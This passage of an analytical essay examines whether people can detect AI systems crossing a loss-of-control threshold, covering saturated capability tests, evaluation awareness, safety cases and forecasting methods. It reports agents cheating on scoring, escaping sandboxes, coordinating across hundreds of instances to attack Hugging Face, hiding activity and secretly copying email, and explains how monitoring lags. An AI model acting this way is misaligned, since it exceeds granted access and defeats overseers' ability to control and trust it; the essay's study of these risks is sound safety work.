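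Hurlstone and colleagues counted how many groups contributed at least $120. Nine out of ten did so when they knew the threshold from the start, but only three out of ten did when they knew just the full range. A warning that the threshold was between $84 and $156 raised this to four, and a warning that it was between $108 and $132 raised it to seven. The narrow warning clearly increased contributions, but with so few groups, the rise from three to seven could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups with the narrow warning contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, although this would have cost just $22 a person.

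### From climate experiments to AI developers

The experiments suggest that a vague fear of losing control of AI won't be enough to make developers hold back. But the results carry over only in part, because AI differs from the chip game. The players' chips added up, so nine generous players could make up for a selfish one, whereas one AI developer could cross the control boundary however careful the others were. Players who kept their chips also saved only a few euros, while a company that wins a race might dominate a huge market. On the other hand, only a few companies can train the largest models, so they can watch each other more easily than nearly 200 countries can.

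Developers also disagree about whether there is a threshold, whereas the players knew there was one. Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. Persuading developers that a control boundary exists might therefore help them cooperate, even if nobody can say where it is.

The most hopeful difference is the size of the loss, because the break-even width in the chip game is proportional to what each player would lose. If a catastrophe cost each player €150 instead of €15, the width would be 158 chips, more than the widest range in the experiment. Barrett and Dannenberg didn't test a loss that large, but the calculation implies that developers who expected a crossing to kill them could have a selfish reason to hold back even if they had only a rough idea of where the boundary was. They would also have to believe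 that holding back would make a difference, which it might not if a rival was about to cross anyway.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about two AI companies that care only about profit. Each company chooses how fast to advance, while safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe. Above that level, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome that Fudenberg and Koh find. If it is high, the companies hold each other back. In between, either outcome is possible. But these companies can see exactly where the safe level is, unlike most players in the experiments. Restraint is harder to sustain if a company can hide its progress until it deploys a model, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

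A compute cap could help by replacing an unknown danger point with a number everyone knows. Most groups succeeded in the version of the chip game that did this. But those players automatically lost €15 if they missed the threshold, while training a model with 10^24 operations doesn't by itself cost a developer anything beyond the computing. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that when a threshold is too uncertain to deter people, an agreement needs penalties of its own. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and enforces its limits with trade restrictions.

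## Why a crossing could go unnoticed

In the example with made-up numbers, the best policy depended mostly on how many crossings people would catch before they caused harm. Nobody knows that number for AI. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reports that the European Commission has quietly hired outside specialists, including METR, to help its regulators spot signs that AI models are evading human oversight. These specialists have to work with tests that have begun to become too easy for the best models, and with companies that don't always know what their own agents are doing.

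### Tests that run out

METR's time horizon measures how much an AI agent can do alone, so it concerns autonomy in the sense of ability. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. It then has an agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which this curve gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success. An agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

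The curve has the form P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k). P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and k from the agent's results. If k is 1, the formula simplifies to h/(h + t), which gives these success rates:

| Time horizon | 1-hour tasks | 8-hour tasks | 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 80% | 33% | 20% |
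| 11.3 hours | 92% | 59% | 41% |
| 71 hours | 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 270 hours | 99.6% | 97% | 94% |

A rise in the horizon from 4 to 11.3 hours would be easy to see, because the success rate on 8-hour tasks would go from 33 to 59 per cent. A rise from 71 to 270 hours is proportionally larger, but it would lift the success rate on those tasks only from 90 to 97 per cent. With 30 tasks of that length, that is about two extra successes, a difference that a couple of badly written tasks could hide or create. Measuring a long horizon accurately requires long tasks, and METR has few of them.

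METR reached this ceiling in spring 2026, when it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a further problem by cheating on some tasks, getting passing scores without doing the work as intended. Its horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, 71 hours if it leaves those runs out, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. The lowest figure is probably the best guide to whether the model can build software unsupervised, but any judgment of whether it could get past its operators has to take into account its skill at finding loopholes.

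METR could write longer tasks, but it would first have to time people doing them. Timing three people on each of 30 tasks that take 100 hours would require 9,000 hours of skilled work, or nearly five years for one full-time employee. If horizons double every four months, the horizon of a company's best models would grow from 16 hours to more than 100 in less than a year.

Anthropic had a similar difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6, which had saturated most of the company's automated tests of autonomy. According to the system card, the testing and safety report published with the model in February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff instead. It asked them whether three months of work on tools and scaffolding would, more likely than not, enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher.

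Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then followed up with the last five, reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final result as zero out of 16. Because Anthropic questioned only the people who had said yes, the count could only go down. A commenter on *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, David Manheim's essay about red lines, called this asymmetric scrutiny.

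Anthropic followed up with the five because several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could manage week-long tasks even with human help. But some of the eleven may also have misunderstood the question, and nobody asked them again. The conclusion may still have been correct. Anthropic expected such judgements to become "substantially more ambiguous" with later models, which is a serious limitation in a method it adopted because its tests had stopped working.

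Under time pressure, Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that ran the model's own evaluations. The company didn't consider this a significant risk, but a developer who relies on a model to repair its own tests has one less independent check on the results.

Supporters of capability thresholds can reply that saturation is itself a warning. A company doesn't need an exact measurement if it treats "we can't rule it out" as a reason for stronger safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. This works once or twice, but after a test has saturated, every later model gets the same near-perfect score, so the test doesn't show how far past the threshold the newest one is.

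### Ability that a test misses

A hard enough test can still give too low a score if the tester doesn't bring out everything the model can do. AISI added nearly 10 percentage points to a model's hacking score just by improving the model's tools and instructions.

A ten-point difference in success rate can correspond to a substantial difference in horizon. In METR's formula with k = 1, the odds of success, P/(1 − P), equal h/t. Raising the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent multiplies the odds, and therefore the horizon, by 1.5. Raising it from 80 to 90 per cent multiplies them by 2.25. This is only a rough guide because AISI's hacking tasks aren't METR's tasks, but a modest difference in supporting software could have as much effect as several months of progress.

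Testing a model in a way that people no longer use it can also lead to weak elicitation. To find out whether Opus 4.6 would help with dangerous biology, Anthropic recruited 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology and gave them up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed reports. One group used the model through its chat website, with web search, and the other had only the internet. The commenter who criticised the survey pointed out that Anthropic had used the same method for the previous model, before its coding agent became popular. Biologists might get much more out of the same model with an agent than through a chat window.

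Developers have a commercial reason to bring out their models' abilities, since they sell the models. They can also allow for a gap between a model's test score and its actual ability. A tester who has seen gaps of 10 points could treat a score of 55 as 65. Choosing a margin is harder for tools that nobody has built yet. If a developer has published a model's weights, other people can combine the model with those tools years later without anyone having to test it again first.

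Trying harder to bring out a model's dangerous abilities may help cause the event that the test was meant to predict. According to Stuff's *experimental ai systems have been going on hacking sprees* (2026), the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested for their "maximal cyber capabilities". Babel's *A fear of AI has overshadowed wars in the US* adds that the testers had relaxed security measures to evaluate the models better. Testers who are more cautious may underestimate what a model can do.

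### Models that recognise a test

People also learn less from a test if the model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that evaluation awareness increased during one experimental training run. The share of cases in which the model's written reasoning showed that it thought it was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026) says the second International AI Safety Report called existing safety mechanisms insufficient, partly because models can recognise tests and conceal abilities during them.

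The tenfold rise happened in a single run, so it is weak evidence of how often released models recognise tests. The researchers could also count only the cases where the model wrote that it recognised a test. It may have recognised tests from the start and begun to mention them later, or it may recognise more tests than it mentions. A model can also recognise a test without changing what it does.

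Some evidence suggests that this awareness affects behaviour. In the same project, models were less likely to act covertly when the researchers made them more aware of being tested, and more likely when the researchers made them less aware. Someone who saw only the test results would then overestimate how honest the models are in normal use.

The more often a model recognises a test, the more misleading the results are. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10 per cent of ordinary tasks, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6 per cent of tests, the rate in the experiment, testers will see covert acts in 7.9 per cent of runs, which is close enough to the true rate to alert them. If it recognises 95 per cent of tests, they will see covert acts in only 0.5 per cent of runs. At the experiment's rate, evaluation awareness makes tests less accurate but still useful, unless the tests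 a model recognises are mainly the important ones. That is possible, because a test in which an agent finds its own weights unguarded looks more artificial than one in which it has to tidy a spreadsheet.

Hiding an ability is also different from behaving well. To look less capable than it is, a model has to consistently fail on purpose at tasks that its training rewarded it for completing. The experiment didn't measure this, so it doesn't show that models do it. For tests of ability, weak elicitation currently seems to be the better-supported worry.

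Stuff reports that in several of the July 2026 incidents, models recognised signs that they had broken into real systems, and only one stopped as a result. The others' misbehaviour didn't depend on being sure that nobody was watching. A more realistic test wouldn't have changed much for a model that carried on whether or not it thought the harm was real.

### More freedom than anyone meant to grant

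A developer can measure a model's abilities correctly and still be wrong about how much freedom the model has. OpenAI meant the agents in its July test to work separately, each in its own sandbox, an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet and the other agents. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

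Nobody told the agents to attack anyone. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* explains that some tasks were effectively impossible to complete as OpenAI had intended, so the agents looked for other ways to satisfy the test. They divided up the work and shared what they found. Some tried to interfere with the scoring, and others explored ways to hide what they were doing. They reached Hugging Face while searching for information that would help.

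Chua's *Is AI getting out of control?* (2026), Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* and Mint's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* give dates for different parts of the story:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | The agents find a way to set up a shared message board |
| 6 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have administrator access to an internal system, and wipes it |
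| 8 July | The agents have access to a message board again |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, which it attributes to an attacker using an AI agent |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside its own network |
| 21 July | The public learns that no person was behind the attack |

It is hard to say on which of these dates OpenAI noticed. The company saw part of the problem on 6 July and acted on it, but the agents were communicating again two days later. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until after the victim had announced it. According to Babel, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI itself had been affected, without realising its own models were responsible.

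Testing the agents one at a time would probably not have predicted this. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. A tester who ran 300 separate trials would have about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no escape. But among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one finds a way out is about 70 per cent. If the agents can talk to each other, that one can tell the rest, and hundreds of them can then use the same method.

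Enikos' *«Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη αρχίζει να ξεφεύγει από τον ανθρώπινο έλεγχο»*, which relays a New York Times analysis, describes a case that began before the July attack. Another group of OpenAI agents had been active since May on an abandoned German-language wiki about programming. OpenAI had given them simple jobs such as collecting economic data, but they started looking for ways to see test questions in advance. Outside researchers made this public a few days after the report on the July attack. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, thinks there may be other cases like it.

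Anthropic granted the extra freedom by mistake. It had misconfigured some evaluations, so models that it believed were in sealed environments could reach the internet. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that several Claude models broke into three organisations, starting as early as April. One of the models posted harmful code where programmers download software, and tried to get at money it had no authority to use. Anthropic found this out only because OpenAI's announcement in July prompted it to check its old tests. Meta also discovered breaches that it hadn't known about, according to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*

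In April, Anthropic's records presumably listed these models as having no access to the outside world. An inspector who used those records to rate the models' autonomy, meaning how much freedom they had been given, would have rated it wrongly and had no reason to suspect the error. Any law that depends on how much autonomy a developer reports would be open to the same error.

Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, thinks commentators exaggerated what OpenAI's agents had done. In his view, OpenAI hadn't restricted them properly, and they followed a logical path to an outside server rather than "hacking" or "cheating". He argues that people panicked because they were willing to accept the AI industry's stories about how powerful its products are. This is a reasonable objection to treating the attack as proof of extraordinary ability, but it doesn't weaken the evidence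 about detection. If ordinary carelessness was enough to let 1,200 agents cooperate without their developer understanding what was happening, a crossing could go unnoticed even with unremarkable models.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for weaknesses of this kind using methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These methods examine how the parts of an organisation interact, because an accident can happen even if no single part fails. Carlucci and colleagues applied them to an imaginary AI company that uses coding agents internally, with controls like those real companies have described publicly. One hazard they identified is that safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy.

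Even a perfectly accurate alarm may come too late, because monitoring can lag behind an agent's actions by 30 minutes in the published descriptions. An agent that acts once every 10 seconds would take 180 actions in that time, and 1,200 such agents would take 216,000.

Others build up gradually. Reviewers check each change to the company's code, but nobody clearly has the job of checking what the changes add up to. If 50 reasonable exceptions each give agents slightly more access, the agents may end up with permissions that no manager would have approved all at once. Carlucci and colleagues also found that a safety framework named someone who could expand a model's use before an audit was complete, but nobody who could reduce or pause it. They caution that companies may have such people without saying so, and that other analysts might have found different hazards.

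### Arguments over whether a line was passed

People could have all the evidence they need and still disagree about whether a line has been crossed. Manheim argues that this is the normal pattern, in which a dangerous capability appears, companies deploy it, and people then argue about definitions. People discussing red lines used to assume that everyone would notice such a capability when it appeared and that something would change.

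One of Manheim's examples is internet access. Early proposals held that AI clearly should not act independently online, or should do so only under intensive human monitoring. Companies now sell agents that browse, write and run code, and the dispute is about permissions and monitoring. At least one coding tool lets users turn off both the approval prompts and the sandbox with an option nicknamed "yolo". Manheim also cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with broad permissions and little supervision. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the site had exposed more than a million credentials.

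Help with chemical and biological weapons is a less clear example. OpenAI treated a model as High in this area while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Nobody can point to a date when AI crossed the line, and Manheim accepts that it may not have crossed it yet. In the comments, one reader objected that equipment, ingredients and laboratory skill matter far more for chemical weapons than anything a language model can explain. Manheim disagreed, and they argued at length without settling the matter, which illustrates his point that a crossing could go unnoticed.

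He overstates the case in places. Most of the lines on his list were proposals that nobody adopted, so crossing them broke no rule. Some thresholds have also led companies to act, as when OpenAI withheld the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra from most users later that year.

Manheim had cited von Wendt's 2022 essay as a list of lines that nobody should cross. Von Wendt replied that he had asked how people could decide when to stop, and hadn't meant to define any lines. He compared giving up on red lines to concluding that criminal law is unnecessary because someone committed a murder. Above all, he thinks a red line should be a rule for what developers may do, such as how much training compute they may use or which safety tests they must run, rather than an alarm that is supposed to stop development when somebody detects a danger.

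His version avoids most of the difficulties with detection. An inspector can work out before training starts whether a run will exceed 10^24 operations, even if every capability test has saturated and the model would recognise each one as a test. But such a rule may set its limit far from the real danger, as with the compute caps. It also needs somebody to enforce it, and Manheim's objection is about enforcement.

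Manheim favours red lines, but only if they are enforced. He thinks each ignored line weakens the next, and illustrates this with an old joke in which the managers of a shrinking reservoir keep moving the "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign further down. He worries that if an AI-enabled attack killed dozens of people, the public would see it as one more crossed line instead of an obvious reason to act. Von Wendt replied that ignoring or redrawing a line is itself a signal, though he accepted that people could become numb if it happened too often.

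They agree that enforcement matters most but disagree about what an unenforced line would do. It might build support for an enforced one, or it might teach companies that nothing happens when they cross it. Neither offers evidence beyond examples, and both effects could be real. Manheim suggests something more modest than a red line, which is that governments should at least be able to monitor these systems and shut them down if they later decide they have to. That ability would be useful wherever the boundary turned out to be, provided that people got the warning before the point of no return.

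### The case that people noticed in time

The events of 2026 can also be read as evidence that detection works. Hugging Face's staff noticed the intruders, blocked them and closed the security holes. OpenAI found its agents and shut them down, and outside investigators then published the details. Anthropic searched its own records and reported breaches that nobody else had discovered. The Center for AI Safety, which treats the events as a warning, says the damage appears to have been limited. None of the incidents was a lasting loss of control.

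Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, nevertheless calls them "significant loss of control events". Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. He has a good case under the European Union's definition, which is based on whether people can reliably direct a model or shut it down. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the attack looks more like a deviation, the mildest kind, because people contained it and the damage seems to have been far below $1.4 billion.

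The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which says that current systems show early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. A large group of experts made that judgement carefully, but the report came out in February, when Opus 4.6 was new and five months before the attack. It also describes the risk as unusually ambiguous.

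How reassuring the record of incidents is depends partly on who noticed them. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, raised the alarm itself, and *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a personal essay on a web forum, suggests that the public might never have learned of the attack if the company had kept quiet. The agents also left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read, and a more capable group might leave fewer. The record also omits any incidents that nobody has found, and those that people do find will tend to be the clumsiest.

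In the made-up example, detection also counted only if it came before the harm. By that standard, people caught neither the attack on Hugging Face nor Anthropic's three breaches in time, though luckily the harm was small. A better example is the case OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, in which one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, and OpenAI reported the case within weeks and tentatively guessed that training the model to resist malicious instructions had caused the behaviour.

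## Methods for locating the line in advance

People who want to act before an AI system crosses the control boundary can try to locate the boundary, show that a particular system is safely below it, or get a warning when systems come close to it. These aims need different evidence. An engineer can show that a bridge will carry a 20-tonne lorry by driving a 40-tonne one over it, without learning what weight would bring the bridge down. Similarly, a developer might be able to show that its own agent can't escape, even if it doesn't know which agents could. A warning requires a sign that reliably appears early enough for developers to act before the danger arrives.

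### Showing that a system can't do something

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into a claim about the system, evidence such as test results, and an argument that links the two. In an inability argument, the claim is that the system can't do some harmful thing. If that is true, it doesn't matter what goals the system has or who is using it.

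Suppose the hosting company from the earlier example wants to show that its agent can't keep copies of itself running on outside servers. The company could list the precursor tasks, or steps the agent would have to complete, such as renting a server, copying the weights to it and installing them. An agent can't succeed at the whole task more often than it succeeds at the hardest necessary step, so the company can test the steps on isolated computers without letting the agent attempt a real escape. AISI's RepliBench is based on the same reasoning.

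Suppose the agent tries to rent a server 1,000 times and never succeeds. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is (1 − p)^1000. When p is 0.3 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent, so the company can be 95 per cent confident that p is no higher than 0.3 per cent. In general, if an event, such as a safety failure, hasn't happened in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

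| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A thousand runs without a safety failure are still consistent with a true rate of 3 failures per 1,000. That rate may be acceptable for an agent that gets one attempt before somebody stops it, but an agent that gets 1,000 attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of causing at least one safety failure.

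The limit also depends on the trials being independent. If the company ran 50 tasks 20 times each, and the agent did much the same thing every time it saw a task, the 1,000 runs would provide little more evidence than 50 runs, and the limit would be closer to 6 per cent. The limit does not apply at all if deployment differs from the test. If the company gives the agent a credit card the following week, the 1,000 failures to rent a server are no longer evidence of whether it can rent one.

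A precursor task can also turn out to be unnecessary. The agents in Air and colleagues' experiment broke into servers instead of renting them, so showing that they couldn't pay for a server would have ruled out only one route. Inability arguments are strongest when every route requires the same step, such as getting hold of the weights, and weakest when the testers list only the steps in the plan they happened to think of.

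Lee and colleagues explain why safety cases are harder to make for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification and can list most of the ways it might fail. Developers discover what an AI model can do only after training it, and its abilities change with instructions, tools and further training. A company that builds on another company's model may not hear about an update. Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to revise the safety case whenever new test results or monitoring data arrive, with outside bodies checking each version and storing it in a registry. Their case study is a government system for assessing contract bids, so it doesn't test whether the approach works for the risk of losing control of an AI.

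### Safety margins and the time between tests

Eventually a model starts passing the precursor tasks, and the developer needs to know how much time is left. A safety margin is meant to provide that time. The developer sets its warning tests to trigger well before a model becomes dangerous, and repeats them often enough that no model can go from safe to dangerous between two tests.

Anthropic tried to locate the line in advance with its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*. It promised to test for dangerous abilities "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve", and to stop training more powerful models if it found such abilities before the safeguards were ready. It modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. The higher AI levels were for systems that nobody had built, which the policy compares to "building the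 airplane while flying it", whereas even the highest biosafety levels are for germs that already exist.

Suppose a model begins to pass the warning tests at a sixth of the compute at which it would become dangerous, and the developer tests after every fourfold increase in compute. In the worst case, the model just misses the warning level at one test and has almost four times as much compute by the next, which leaves a margin of only about 1.5. If better chips and algorithms together are worth a ninefold increase in compute each year, as in the earlier example, the full sixfold margin would last about ten months, but the remaining factor of 1.5 would last only about two. A developer that needs six months to build its safeguards would have to test more often or choose a larger margin.

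The calculation assumes that the developer knows how far the warning is from the danger, which requires some idea of where the danger is. A developer could roughly estimate that distance from milder abilities, by recording how much compute separated the first model that passed an easy hacking test from the first that passed a hard one. But the gap might be different for the dangerous ability, and a single new version of a model might cross it, as the jump in Air and colleagues' results suggests.

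Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has promised a risk report every three to six months, according to GovAI. Each report must cover all the company's public models, and any internal ones that could pose significant extra risks. Anthropic also tests new models when it releases them, but the regular interval is now based on time instead of compute. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it increases by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 3 in six, so this schedule need not be less frequent than testing after every fourfold increase. If the pace of progress doubled, those factors would be 3 and 9. A fixed period therefore gives less protection as progress speeds up, when people need it most. An interval based on compute would adjust automatically, but only to the extent that the developer counted improvements in algorithms and tools as well as chips.

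### Predicting abilities from weaker models

Developers could use a smaller margin if they could predict their next model's abilities. This is fairly easy when current models have already begun to improve at a task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, note that OpenAI has extended such trends across a 1,000-fold increase in compute. They studied the harder case in which every existing model does no better than chance.

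Snell and colleagues use fine-tuning, which is extra training for an already trained model on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at an earlier stage of general training than other models, and that fine-tuning on more examples makes this happen earlier still. They therefore fine-tuned weak models on different numbers of examples, measured how that stage shifted, and extrapolated to almost no examples. This gave an estimate of when a model without fine-tuning would begin to succeed.

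They made their predictions using models with 3 billion weights and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. The last column below converts their results into time, again assuming ninefold growth a year.

| Task | How far ahead they could predict, in compute | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects | 4.3-fold | 8 months |
| School maths problems | 3.9-fold | 7 months |
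| Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3-fold | 5 months |
| Common-sense questions | 1.9-fold | 4 months |

This is an achievement, since the weaker models didn't appear to have these abilities at all. Snell and colleagues also tried the method on difficult programming problems, which Meta's Llama 2 models almost never solved. They predicted that a model of the same kind would begin to solve them at about 325 billion weights (range 250 to 500 billion). The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion, so they couldn't check the prediction.

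The method assumes that the future model resembles current ones in design and training. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents that have to combine many skills, and escaping human control presumably requires this. A developer using the method would also need at least a few hundred good examples of the dangerous task, and would have to train models to do it better.

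Another approach is to extend the trend in the length of tasks that models can do. To measure length, METR times people doing the tasks, while *BRIDGE*, published in February 2026, uses how often AI models solve a task to estimate how long it would take a person. *BRIDGE* finds that the best models of 2025 had an even chance of completing tasks that would take a person between 1 and 2.5 hours, and that this length doubled about every six months.

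If that trend had continued from 2.5 hours at the end of 2025, models would have reached 16 hours in about spring 2027. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview reached that length a year earlier, and even the bottom of METR's range was about half a year ahead. The comparison is loose because the two groups use different tasks and get their human times differently, but it shows how much the date of a predicted crossing can depend on who is measuring. The doubling time also matters, since going from 2 hours to 100 takes 34 months if the length doubles every six months and 23 months if it doubles every four.

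Tests that have become too easy can still help predict how models will do on harder tasks, because two models that both get every question right may have solved them in noticeably different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI judge compared how newer and older models had solved the same easy tasks. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how well the newer models would do on harder tasks that the judge had not seen. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 5.3 times smaller than if they had assumed that every new model was as capable as the average one from the previous half-year.

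The judge needed to see the models' reasoning. Hiding it made the errors three to four times larger in coding, hacking and science, which is a problem for outsiders because companies often don't reveal their models' reasoning. The method was also unreliable in earlier periods. In maths and science, it failed to beat the simple assumption in four of the ten periods tested. Judges from late 2024 badly underestimated the first reasoning models, which came out in early 2025 and work through a problem at length before answering. A forecaster who has seen only one kind of model may miss the arrival of a new kind, when a warning would be most valuable.

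These methods all predict what AI will be able to do, but the control boundary also depends on the people and systems overseeing the AI. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that a weaker AI generally becomes less likely to oversee a stronger one successfully as the capability gap between them widens, at a rate that depends on the task.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

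A model may have an ability that appears so rarely that no test of a practical size would reveal it. A developer might test a model on a few thousand requests, while the public sends billions every day. If a behaviour doesn't appear in n test requests, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on its rate, but not an estimate.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to estimate from a test set how risky the worst request would be in a larger set. A model's answers vary, so the same request may produce a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one once. The researchers measure the probability of a harmful answer for each test request, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest. In their formula, if p is the highest probability in a set, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

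For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 1,000 tries. The base-10 logarithm of the rate has gone from −4 to −3, three-quarters of its previous size. If it shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in requests, it would be −2.25 at 10,000 requests, or about once in 180 tries, and about −1.7 at 100,000 requests, or once in 50. A developer who had seen no harmful answers in an ordinary test could therefore learn that somebody would probably get one soon after release.

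Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is a wide range, since a forecast of 1 per cent would count as correct if the truth were 0.1 or 10 per cent. But across all their settings, their method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method.

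They also tested behaviour closer to a loss of control by giving a model multiple-choice questions about whether to seek power, resist being switched off or copy its weights elsewhere. Each question had one acceptable answer and one misaligned answer. They varied the background instructions, for example telling the model to be a medical assistant with one personality or a sales assistant with another. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were wrong by 5 percentage points on average. They were wrong by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test set had made the misaligned answer more likely than the acceptable one.

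A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what it would do as an agent. The forecasts also assume that requests after release resemble those in the test, but an attacker will try new ones until something works. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test, still far short of billions of requests.

An alternative is to search for the rare behaviour directly. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark, measures how efficiently different methods produce realistic examples of a behaviour that a model seldom shows. None of the earlier training methods did better than a simple baseline, which generates answers at random until some show the behaviour and then fine-tunes a model on them. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 answers, the baseline has to generate 100,000 answers on average to find each example, so it works only for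 behaviour common enough to find by chance.

### Whether the forecasts have held

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most direct tests of safety forecasts, run by OpenAI. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted how often the replies fell into each of 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about what the model had done. These rates were the forecasts, which the researchers checked after the new model's release by running the same grader on its real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all.

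The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between one model and the next, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 84 per cent of the time. In the cases Williams and colleagues could compare with OpenAI's usual tests, which use requests chosen because they had caused trouble before, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time and the usual tests 54 per cent.

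Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates of misbehavior, though they had updated the method after the model's release. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. That assumption did well because most of the rates had hardly changed. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half. This matters for the control boundary because assuming that the next model will be like the last one cannot predict when a model will cross it.

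The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of their largest errors to mismatches between the simulation and real use. They suspect that the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they have since corrected. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulation had matched real use perfectly. Their method would still have revealed calculator hacking before the release of the first model that did it, although nobody had been looking for it.

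Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for models to recognise tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The rate for conversations simulated by replaying real ones was much closer to the rate for real conversations than to the rate for ordinary tests.

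The method is weakest for very rare events and for agents. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including. Their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour is about 0.003 per cent. By the 3/n rule, it takes around 100,000 conversations without the misbehaviour to rule out a rate that high.

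A developer can't safely let an untested agent use real tools, since it might do the harm the developer is trying to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools. When the simulating model was given a copy of the relevant code, records of past tool use and other help, an AI judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, almost as often as if it were guessing. This is encouraging for ordinary coding work, but Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show the method would still work if models' abilities or access suddenly changed. The method also wouldn't have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were taking a test, not answering users.

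### What no general procedure can decide

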